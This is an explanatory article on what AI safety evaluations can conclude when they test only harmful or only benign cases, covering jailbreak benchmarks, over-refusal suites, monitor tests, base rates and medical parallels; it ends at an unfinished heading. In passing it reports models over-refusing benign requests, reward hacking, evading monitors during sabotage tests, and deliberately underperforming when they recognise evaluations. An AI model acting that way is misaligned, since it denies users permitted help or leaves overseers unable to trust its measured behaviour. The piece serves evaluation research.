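# What safety evaluations can conclude when they test only harmful or only benign cases

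## The two errors a safety test can measure

A safety evaluation runs an AI system on a set of test cases and counts how often it behaves as it should. A chat model that refuses every request scores 100 out of 100 on a test of harmful requests and 0 out of 100 on a test of benign ones. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, remark that such a model "would score perfectly on any safety benchmark" and still be useless, which is true of any benchmark made up of harmful requests. A model that complies with every request gets the opposite scores. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, point out that it would get a perfect score on their safe prompts while being highly unsafe for many uses.

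The same two errors occur in other safety systems. A filter that blocks messages or a monitor that flags another model's actions can miss a harmful case, or block or flag a benign one. Many evaluations are *one-sided tests*, which measure only one of these errors because their cases are all harmful or all benign.

### The rates and where they come from

A system *fires* when it treats a case as harmful: a model refuses, a filter blocks, a monitor flags. Suppose a chat model receives 200 requests, 20 of them harmful and 180 benign, and refuses 18 of the harmful ones and 9 of the benign ones. (The counts are invented.)

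| | Fires | Does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Benign | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

The *detection rate* is the share of harmful cases on which the system fires, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The *miss rate* is one minus the detection rate, or 10%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of benign cases on which the system fires, here 9 of 180, or 5%. Statisticians call the detection rate sensitivity or the true-positive rate, and machine-learning papers call it recall. For a model that refuses, the false-alarm rate is usually called the over-refusal rate.

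*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the *harm gap* as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 85 percentage points in the example. A gap of zero means that the system does not tell harmful cases from benign ones. The model that refuses everything has a gap of zero (100 minus 100), as do the model that refuses nothing and one that refuses at random half the time.

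Two more quantities depend on the mix of cases. The *base rate* is the share of harmful cases among those the system meets in use. If the 200 requests were its real traffic, the base rate would be 10%. *Precision* is the share of the cases the system fires on that are harmful, here 18 of 27, or 67%. A harmful-only test gives the detection rate, and a benign-only test gives the false-alarm rate. Calculating the harm gap requires both rates, and calculating precision also requires the base rate.

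Some papers combine both errors into one number. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) treats refusals of harmful requests as recall and refusals of benign requests as false positives, and reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 penalises both errors, but like precision, it depends on the mix of harmful and benign requests. The invented model has an F1 of 0.77. If the test had 20 benign requests instead of 180, the same model with the same 5% false-alarm rate would have an F1 of 0.92.

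A new release can reduce one error while increasing the other. On cybersecurity-related test cases for its coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also wrongly refuses more benign ones. Testing only one kind of request would have shown either an improvement or a regression, but not both. Whether the harm gap grew depends on which change was larger.

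### Three families of one-sided test

Jailbreak and refusal benchmarks test models only on harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues use "refusal benchmarks" for sets of harmful questions to which the only safe response is a refusal. The one they run, SORRY-Bench, has 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories that range from hate speech to unqualified medical advice. A jailbreak benchmark adds an attack. In the usual procedure, as *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) describes it, researchers start from a list of forbidden prompts, an algorithm disguises each prompt, and a judge, often another language model, scores the responses. The main result is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that the judge scores as fulfilled. Harmful-only sets are common in broader collections too. Of the five benchmarks that Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues combined in *HELM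 Safety* to compare 24 models, three consist of unsafe prompts or attacks, one tests for social bias, and only XSTest mixes safe and unsafe prompts. Researchers may also use only the harmful prompts from a mixed benchmark. The refusal experiment in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), for example, uses the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench and none of the benign ones.

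Over-refusal suites instead measure how often a model refuses requests it should answer. For XSTest, which set the pattern, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as a question about killing a Python process (a running program). They also minimally edited safe prompts to make 200 unsafe ones, to catch models that comply with everything, though they say these don't fully evaluate safety. Later work often tests only benign prompts. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), for instance, computes an over-refusal rate on 913 benign prompts from the OR-Bench-Hard suite, as the share of prompts for which a detector matches the response to standard refusal phrases.

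The third family tests monitors and classifiers, either on misbehaviour alone or on normal activity alone. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks or deliberately underperforming. Every such run is a harmful case, so the result is a miss rate. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a self-published test of the classifier attached to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, uses only harmless multiple-choice exam questions, so every block is a false alarm. Sometimes a capability benchmark provides evidence about false alarms by accident. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions when the firm tried to measure its capabilities.

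### Choosing cases by class or by past outcome

All of the tests above are one-sided because they contain only harmful or only benign cases. A test can also be one-sided because its cases were chosen by how earlier models handled them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluation as a set of prompts from real use that previously induced misbehaviour. Such cases are *selected failures*, kept because an earlier model got them wrong.

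Testing only the prompts that an old model failed can make a new model look safer when it isn't. Suppose each model misbehaves on 10 out of 1,000 prompts, a failure rate of 1%, and only 3 of those prompts are the same. If an evaluator keeps only the 10 prompts on which the old model failed, the recorded responses show 10 failures out of 10 for the old model and 3 out of 10 for the new one. The new model appears much better, though the two are equally good, and both measured failure rates are far above the 1% on the full set.

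OpenAI says in the Astra system card that it built its Production Benchmarks around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It gives a similar warning about a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which came from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. Those models refuse less often on that set, which OpenAI says is expected. Selected failures are still a sensible way to check whether a new model repeats known mistakes. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because its earlier tests had become too easy to show further progress.

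An evaluator can choose prompts by class, by outcome, or by both. An over-refusal suite, for example, could keep only benign prompts that an earlier model wrongly refused. Choosing by class leaves one error unmeasured, while choosing by outcome distorts the measurement of any error the test does cover.

### Why attack success is not one minus refusal

A model can respond to a harmful request without either refusing or giving a harmful answer, so an attack success rate of 3% doesn't always mean a detection rate of 97%. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful chemistry requests to several GPT models, three times each. GPT-5.2 explicitly refused 98.7% of the time and gave a harmful answer the other 1.3%. GPT-6-Luna gave a harmful answer only 2.7% of the time, but it explicitly refused just 46.0% of the time, and about half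 of its responses were neither.

Lee and colleagues caution that the two rates come from different methods, a keyword search for refusals and three judges built on GPT-5.5 for harmful answers. They add that the rates do not establish what the remaining responses contain. Some may be refusals worded in ways the keyword search did not cover, but there are two other reasons a response might be counted in neither rate.

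A model can respond safely to a harmful request without refusing it. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a study of a jailbreak defence, instructs its judge to label a response harmful only if it materially assists the harmful request, so a general discussion of safety or a harmless alternative counts as safe. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks similarly use the rate of "safe completions" as their main metric, and a completion can be safe whether or not the model refuses.

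A model can also comply uselessly. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instructs its refusal judge to count a garbled or irrelevant response as a refusal only if it clearly declines. A model that tries to help but gets the chemistry wrong therefore doesn't raise the refusal rate, and it doesn't raise the attack success rate either if the judge notices the mistake. This is a much weaker kind of safety than a safe answer. Lee and colleagues doubt that technical errors will keep protecting people as models improve.

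Neither rate has a fixed definition. If a response opens with an apology and then answers the question in full, *Dialectics of Alignment* counts it as a refusal because its detector checks only the opening. The judge in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* counts it as an answer, and Röttger and colleagues have a separate category, partial refusal. On the attack side, early studies often searched the response for refusal phrases and counted everything else as a success, which makes attack success equal to one minus refusal by definition. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) calls this a weak proxy for compliance. More elaborate judges also make mistakes. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a model asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner produced a bland sentence about the economy, and the SORRY-Bench evaluator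 marked the request as fulfilled.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Lee and colleagues mostly count a request as a success for the attacker if any one of three responses is harmful. For GPT-5.2 running inside DrugAgent, a software layer for drug discovery, the success rate is 72% by this count and 50% when averaged over single responses. Even with perfect judges, subtracting 72% from 100% would not give the refusal rate averaged over single responses.

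### Why evaluators build one-sided tests

Safety suites often test only harmful or only benign cases, mostly because each suite was designed to study one failure. Zhang and colleagues explain that attack benchmarks leave out benign requests because a benign request involves no attack to measure. Röttger and colleagues saw that existing resources mostly covered unsafe prompts, so they offered the safe prompts in XSTest as a complement. Both decisions are reasonable for the researchers who made them, but it is a mistake to treat a score from one suite as an assessment of the whole system.

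Sampling real traffic instead would require a very large sample, because harmful cases are rare in it. Williams and colleagues note that safety evaluations often stress-test a model in situations that are very unlikely to occur in use. An evaluator who wants several hundred such cases has to write them or search for them, and has little reason to collect ordinary requests as well. Over-refusal suites have a similar problem, since a model that answers nearly all everyday questions will show its false alarms only on prompts that resemble harmful ones.

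Some kinds of misbehaviour are so rare that real examples are hard to collect. Williams and colleagues tracked what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (doing well on the measure used in training without doing the intended task). It occurred about 35 times per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.4's real traffic. A random sample of 10,000 responses would therefore contain three or four examples, and collecting 100 for a test set would take roughly 284,000 responses. For a behaviour ten times rarer, which is close to the lowest rate the study aimed to detect, it would take nearly 3 million, more than twice the 1.3 million conversations analysed. This problem is most common in tests of monitors, and it is one reason to instruct a model to misbehave, as OpenAI did with Astra. Evaluators can produce as many harmful cases as they want this way, but a model that misbehaves under instruction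 may not look much like one that does so unprompted.

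## What can be inferred from one error rate alone

A filter that blocks 95% of the messages in a harmful-only test could have any false-alarm rate (the share of benign messages it blocks). The detection rate depends only on harmful messages, so an engineer could change the filter's response to every benign message without changing the test results.

The harm gap is d − f, where d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. A harmful-only test doesn't measure f, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so the gap can be anything from d − 1 to d. For a filter that blocks 95% of harmful messages, the gap is 95 percentage points if it blocks no benign messages, zero if it blocks 95% of them, and −5 points if it blocks them all. A benign-only test measures f but not d, so the gap can be anything from −f to 1 − f.

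If a filter detects 20% of harmful messages, the gap between its detection rate and its false-positive rate can't exceed 20 points, even if it never flags a benign message. But the lower limit of the gap is d − 1, where d is the detection rate, and this is never above zero. A harmful-only test can therefore prove that a system separates harmful from benign cases poorly, but not that it separates them well, or even at all.

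The rates at which a real system blocks harmful and benign messages are usually linked. Many filters give each message a score and block those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. An evaluator who knows how the rates move together, which statisticians plot as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, can infer one from the other. But drawing that curve requires testing both kinds of case, so the information about benign messages comes from an earlier test that included them.

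### Claims that need only one kind of case

One case of real help with a harmful request proves that a model has a weakness, no matter how many other harmful requests it refuses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that people often use red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) as this kind of "existence proof", without trying to measure a rate. Likewise, one wrong refusal of a benign request proves that the model has false alarms.

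Answering a test prompt is a safety failure only if the prompt is actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the 160 supposedly harmful prompts in a large jailbreak study and found that many were harmless, including a question about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of ten prompts about political activities, might violate it for seven, and clearly would not for two, so a model that answers those two has not failed.

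Judges make mistakes, so a failure is stronger evidence if the evaluator can reproduce it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, estimates that if a procedure produces a spurious finding with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce the harmful output by 1/ε, or by 20 if ε is 5%. Finding no harmful output hardly changes those odds, because a model that produces it very rarely would probably also pass.

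A one-sided test also estimates one error rate for requests drawn in the same way, scored by the same judge and given the same number of attempts. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though they aren't meant to. Kaur points out that they could still resemble real attacks, but knows of no large public collection of real attacks to test this against.

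An error rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports 4 failures on 328 held-out prompts. That gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. Users receive responses, so they would care about the rate per response. Readers can't work out that rate because Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

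When a standard has two requirements, a model that fails either one fails the standard. If a company requires at least 90% detection and at most 5% false alarms, a model that detects 70% of harmful requests has failed, and testing it on benign requests can't change that. A model that detects 97% has met the detection requirement but may still fail the false-alarm requirement.

Finally, an evaluator can compare two versions of a system on the error that the test measures. If version B misses fewer harmful cases than version A on the same test, B is better in that respect, though its false alarms may have risen, as they did for Claude Sonnet 5.

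According to Chouldechova and colleagues, even this limited comparison is valid only if both numbers estimate the same quantity and measure it accurately. In one published comparison they discuss, one attack had a success rate of 89% and another 31% on the same model. The researchers had sampled 392 responses per prompt for the more successful attack and scored the most promising one, but had sampled only one response per prompt for the other. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response each time, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the 160 prompts, undisguised, to one of the study's safest models and sampled 50 responses to each. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response was judged harmful.

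A judge's errors can also create a difference between two equally safe models. If the true attack success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge correctly marks as harmful, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marks as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on their responses. The numbers work out if, for instance, the judge catches 90% of the second model's harmful responses but also marks 30% of its harmless ones.

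When two models both have low harm rates, a difference between them is also hard to distinguish from chance. By Kaur's calculation, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so the chance of detecting the same fall is about 23%. Many published differences between models with low harm rates could easily be noise.

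### When a test finds no errors

The true error rate can be above zero even when a test finds no errors. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/n. If a test finds no errors in 300 cases, the true rate could still be 1%.

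*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. It gives the rule for samples above 30 and credits it to Hanley. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). By that formula, the limit falls to 10% after 29 clean trials, 1% after 299 and 0.1% after 2,995. A clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives a limit of 0.57%.

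The limit applies only to the error the test measures. If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, its miss rate is probably below 1%, but its harm gap could still be anywhere from about zero to 100 points.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. In the extreme case, 300 prompts might consist of 10 requests, each worded 30 ways, with the model always treating all 30 versions alike. The test would then have only 10 independent cases, and the upper limit would be 26% instead of 1%. For milder clustering, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts are equivalent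 to about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 3.4%. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and recommends modelling the clustering directly.

Representative sampling is a stronger assumption, and adding more prompts cannot make up for an unrepresentative sample. Kaur gives the example of a model that fails only on one type of request, which almost never appears in the test but makes up most of the model's real use. The test will show few or no failures, but the model will fail most of the time in use. *R-BED* therefore requires independent trials from the conditions in which the system will operate. A test of only harmful cases can at best represent the harmful part of those conditions.

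A judge that misses failures weakens the limit further. If it recognises only half of the harmful responses, the true rate could be as high as 2% even when it marks none of 300 responses as harmful.

How reassuring a clean result should be also depends on which harm rates are plausible. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with twice the harm rate of the other, on a test of 520 prompts. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3, since a model with either rate would probably pass.

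Kaur correctly concludes that for common harms a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. But at a failure rate of 1%, an evaluator would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate, though weaker than a clean result. It proves that the weakness exists and suggests that it is uncommon.

Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence with far fewer trials, but only if their attacks mostly fail against safe models. In an invented example from Kaur, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9. If the campaign would also have succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. The campaign is a detector whose harmful cases are unsafe models, and its success rate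 against them is not enough to determine its false-alarm rate, which is how often it succeeds against acceptable models. Kaur also warns that a campaign in which an expert adapts a hundred prompts counts as one trial, because each prompt depends on the responses before it.

### Tests made from an earlier model's failures

Testing models on prompts chosen because the old model failed on them, as in OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluation, favours the new model even if the two are equally good. Rerunning the old model on those prompts may remove this bias, depending on why the models fail.

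Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of failing any given prompt. If an evaluator runs the old model on 1,000 prompts and keeps only the 100 or so it failed, the old model's recorded failure rate on those prompts is 100%, while the new model's is about 10%.

Rerunning the old model fixes this completely, because its original failures were due to chance and it also fails about 10% of the time on new attempts. The evaluator should never compare a new model's fresh responses with the old model's recorded ones.

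Rerunning the old model on the selected prompts does not make the comparison fair if each model has its own weak spots. Suppose the old model fails half the time on 200 of the 1,000 prompts and never on the rest. The new model does the same with its own 200, which overlap with the old model's only by chance. Both models then fail 10% of the time overall. The 100 or so prompts the evaluator selected are all weak spots of the old model, so it fails about 50 of them on a rerun. Only about 20 are also weak spots of the new model, which fails about 10. If the old model always failed on its weak spots, it would fail every selected prompt again, and the rerun would not correct the comparison at all.

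| How the models fail | Old model, recorded | Old model, rerun | New model | True rate of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By chance on any prompt | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Half the time on 200 prompts of their own | 100% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Always on 100 prompts of their own | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Let p be the old model's chance of failing a given prompt and q the new model's, and suppose both average μ over all prompts. On the selected prompts, the rerun failure rate is μ + Var(p)/μ for the old model and μ + Cov(p, q)/μ for the new one. The remaining bias is the difference, (Var(p) − Cov(p, q))/μ. It is zero if the old model is equally likely to fail every prompt, or if both models have the same chance of failing each prompt.

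A new version trained from the old one probably shares many of its weak spots, so this bias should be smaller between successive versions than between different companies' models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examines a related problem in benchmarks where researchers had used one model to filter out questions. The ranking of other models depended on which model did the filtering. The remaining questions could also be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter. An evaluator can avoid favouring either model by collecting failures from both in the same way and then rerunning both. The measured rates will still be too high, but two equally good models with equally concentrated weak spots will get the same score on average.

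### Selection on the dependent variable

Social scientists call the general mistake selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, says that a researcher who studies only the successes collects "only half the information needed". The researcher learns what the successes have in common, but not whether the failures share it.

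Geddes's main example is a theory that repressing labour helps poor countries grow. Scholars had mostly studied fast growers, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all of which restricted unions. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, where growth was unusually high, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In the larger sample, which included slow growers, it accounted for 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Geddes adds that this simple test doesn't disprove the theory, since other factors could obscure a real effect.

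Researchers looking for warning signs of AI misbehaviour need to know how common a sign is across all sessions, not only those with misbehaviour. Suppose an agent misbehaved in 50 sessions, and 45 of them lasted more than an hour. If 90% of all sessions last more than an hour, long sessions are no more likely than short ones to involve misbehaviour. A monitor that flagged long sessions would detect 90% of the misbehaviour, but it would also flag about 90% of the sessions without misbehaviour, so its harm gap would be about zero.

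The analogy is looser for an ordinary jailbreak benchmark, because its designers choose requests for being harmful, before the model has responded, and so don't select on the response. The benchmark lacks a comparison group, but this doesn't distort its detection rate. Choosing cases because the model failed on them does select on the response, and that distorts the rate. Evaluators can also add test cases and rerun the model, whereas Geddes could not create more countries or rerun the period from 1960 to 1982.

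Collier and Mahoney's article *Insights and Pitfalls* cites both Geddes and King, Keohane and Verba's well-known textbook *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994) on selection bias. It accepts that researchers who study a few cases need to worry about the bias, but adds that misunderstandings about the dependent variable sometimes stall debates about it. The same confusion is possible in safety evaluations, because a set of transcripts that all contain misbehaviour is a biased sample for studying what causes misbehaviour but a good one for measuring how often a monitor misses it.

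### What medicine learned about testing tests

Medical diagnosis is a closer parallel, because a diagnostic test has the same two error rates as a safety system. In a case–control study, researchers recruit people who have a disease separately from people who don't. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) explains that this design can measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, but not precision, because the researchers decide how many people of each kind to include. A jailbreak benchmark corresponds to the group with the disease, and an over-refusal suite to the group without it.

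Positive and negative cases can be sampled separately and still give sound estimates of accuracy. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, started with 1,295 consecutive patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in a deep vein. From these, they repeatedly drew patients with and without a clot, in ratios from 1:1 to 1:4. The estimates of accuracy were very similar to those from all 1,295 patients because both groups came from the same clinical population.

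A study makes a test look better than it is when the two groups it compares are unusually easy to tell apart. *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (Ransohoff and Feinstein, 1978) reviewed why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after a promising start. One of the two main problems it identified was that studies included too narrow a range of patients, with or without the disease. This is now called spectrum bias. Very sick patients are easy to detect, and very healthy ones rarely cause false alarms.

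Kohn and colleagues describe a blood test for acute heart failure that had a false-alarm rate of 24% among 842 patients who were short of breath for some other reason. Of these patients, 72 had a chronic heart condition that tends to raise the test result, and excluding them would have lowered the rate to about 18%. Leaving out unclear results can similarly lower the measured error rate. Two small studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots, which may have excluded unclear scans, found a detection rate of 100%. A third study, which made the examiners decide on every scan, found 70%. An AI benchmark would be open to the same bias if its designers dropped every request on which their annotators disagreed.

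Lijmer and colleagues measured the overall effect in 1999, using 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* summarises their result as a threefold overestimate of performance in case–control studies (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Performance here means the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a test is positive for a sick person divided by the odds that it is positive for a healthy one. A test that detects 80% of cases with 20% false alarms has an odds ratio of 16. Tripling that ratio would make it look like a test with about 87% detection and 13% false alarms. The review warns that medical AI can get inflated scores in the same way if researchers validate it without patients whose conditions mimic the disease.

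Spectrum bias can make an AI system look better or worse on a safety test than it would on more typical cases. A filter will look good if the test's harmful cases are blatant and its benign cases are exam questions. But jailbreak benchmarks use disguised harmful requests, and XSTest uses benign prompts written to resemble unsafe ones, so both can make a system look worse. The threefold figure therefore can't be used to correct AI results.

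Kohn and colleagues argue that a biased study is still useful if the reader knows the direction of the bias. Results that go against the expected bias are the most informative. If a diagnostic test causes many false alarms even among healthy medical students, it will do badly among patients with similar diseases. Likewise, a filter that often blocks harmless exam questions will probably have trouble with harmless questions about poisons. If a model answers nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts, it probably answers everyday questions too.

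Verification bias arises when a positive test result makes doctors more likely to check whether a patient has the disease, and the study includes only the patients they checked. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 1,366 children, all of whom had their appendix removed. Pain in the lower right abdomen was present in 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without it. These figures don't show that the pain is useless for diagnosis, because surgeons rarely operated on a child who didn't have it. The study therefore left out most of the children without the pain, both those who were well and the few whose appendicitis had gone unnoticed.

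A company that reviews only the conversations its monitor flags will have the same problem. The monitor will have caught every confirmed case of misbehaviour in the company's records, so its detection rate will appear to be 100%. This is easier to fix in AI than in medicine, because reviewers can read a random sample of unflagged conversations, which doesn't require surgery. If misbehaviour is rare, though, they may have to read a great many conversations to find one missed case.

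The medical analogy also assumes that there is a fact about who has the disease, which surgeons can check by examining the appendix. Examining a chemistry question can't establish whether it is harmful, because that may depend on who is asking and on the company's policy, as the seven borderline political prompts show. Two evaluators could measure different detection rates for the same model if they disagree about which cases belong in the test.

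### Attackers adapt and diseases do not

The most important difference is that attackers respond to the safety system. The symptoms of appendicitis don't change after doctors publish a study of them, so a detection rate measured in one group of patients should hold for similar patients later. An attacker can find out what a filter blocks and try something else. If a filter stops 99 out of 100 types of attack, its detection rate is 99% on a test with equal numbers of each. Once attackers discover the remaining type and use only that, the detection rate falls to zero, though the filter hasn't changed.

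Attackers can also try again. Someone with a 1% chance of success per attempt will probably succeed within 70 independent attempts, even without learning anything from the failures. The 3/n rule doesn't cover either problem, because it assumes that future cases will come from the same source as the test cases, and the attackers who matter most may behave differently from those in the test.

Most benign users are not trying to trigger a false alarm, so a false-alarm rate should change less between testing and real use than a detection rate does. It can still change as people find new uses for a system or learn to reword questions it refused.

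Unlike a blood sample, a model can also change its behaviour in response to being tested. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognise. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any number of harmful cases and still fail in use.

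## How the base rate changes the verdict

Suppose a filter detects 95% of harmful messages and blocks 1% of benign ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, about 99% of the messages it blocks are harmful. If only one message in 1,000 is harmful, the figure is about 8.7%, although neither error rate has changed.

This share is the filter's precision, and it depends on the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate p. Out of N cases, pN are harmful, and the filter fires on pdN of them. The other (1 − p)N are benign, and it fires on (1 − p)fN of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms, N cancels out:

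precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

For the filter above, a million messages would produce these results:

| Base rate | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The harm gap is 94 points in every row. OpenAI found calculator hacking in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate of 35 cases per 100,000. If harmful cases were that common, precision would be 3.2%.

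The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a blocked message is harmful are the odds before filtering, p/(1 − p), multiplied by d/f. For this filter d/f is 95, so odds of 1 to 999 become 95 to 999. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates how large d/f must be to reach a given precision. For half the alarms to be correct, d/f must be at least 99 at a base rate of 1% and at least 999 at 0.1%. For 90% to be correct at a base rate of 1%, it must be at least 891. Pollanen also proves that recalibrating a system's scores can't help, because rescaling them leaves the cases in the same order.

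The system with the higher d/f has higher precision at every base rate, but a balanced test can make the difference look small. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of detectors. At a base rate of 1%, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct, against 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high. These figures imply that precision on a balanced test would be about 99% for the single detector and 94% for the ensemble.

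Overall accuracy is a poor guide when harmful cases are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, the example filter classifies 99.0% of messages correctly, while a filter that never blocks anything classifies 99.9% correctly.

### The argument in computer security

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to systems that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

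Axelsson then imagines a small network with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Counting ten records as one event, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, for a precision of about 2%.

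The detection rate matters much less here. Lowering it from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concludes that false alarms are the limiting factor in such a system, and that engineers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect. Several detectors in published tests had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than would be acceptable on the imagined network.

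Part of Axelsson's argument depends on how people respond to alarms. There were no experiments on security staff, but research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. If staff stop reading the alarms, a detector that scores 95% on a test may prevent almost nothing.

Axelsson also notes that it is hard to decide what counts as one case. An AI company might count messages, conversations or users, and the rates for each can be very different. If the example filter checks every message separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, a benign conversation of 50 messages has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

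A recent version of the argument concerns deepfakes. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, consider a defence that interrupts calls and messages when it suspects an impersonator. In their hypothetical example it handles 100,000 interactions and prevents 90% of attacks:

| Base rate | Benign interactions left alone | Attacks prevented | Benign interactions interrupted | Precision |
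|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The third row describes a better defence, with a tenth of the false alarms, which raises precision about as much as a tenfold increase in the base rate would. Ho and colleagues count an attack as prevented only if the victim doesn't carry out the attacker's request, which is a stricter standard than detection. They also warn that a false-alarm rate measured on deliberately difficult benign cases may overstate the rate in ordinary traffic, so using an over-refusal suite's rate in the precision formula would usually underestimate precision.

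### How many benign cases a test needs

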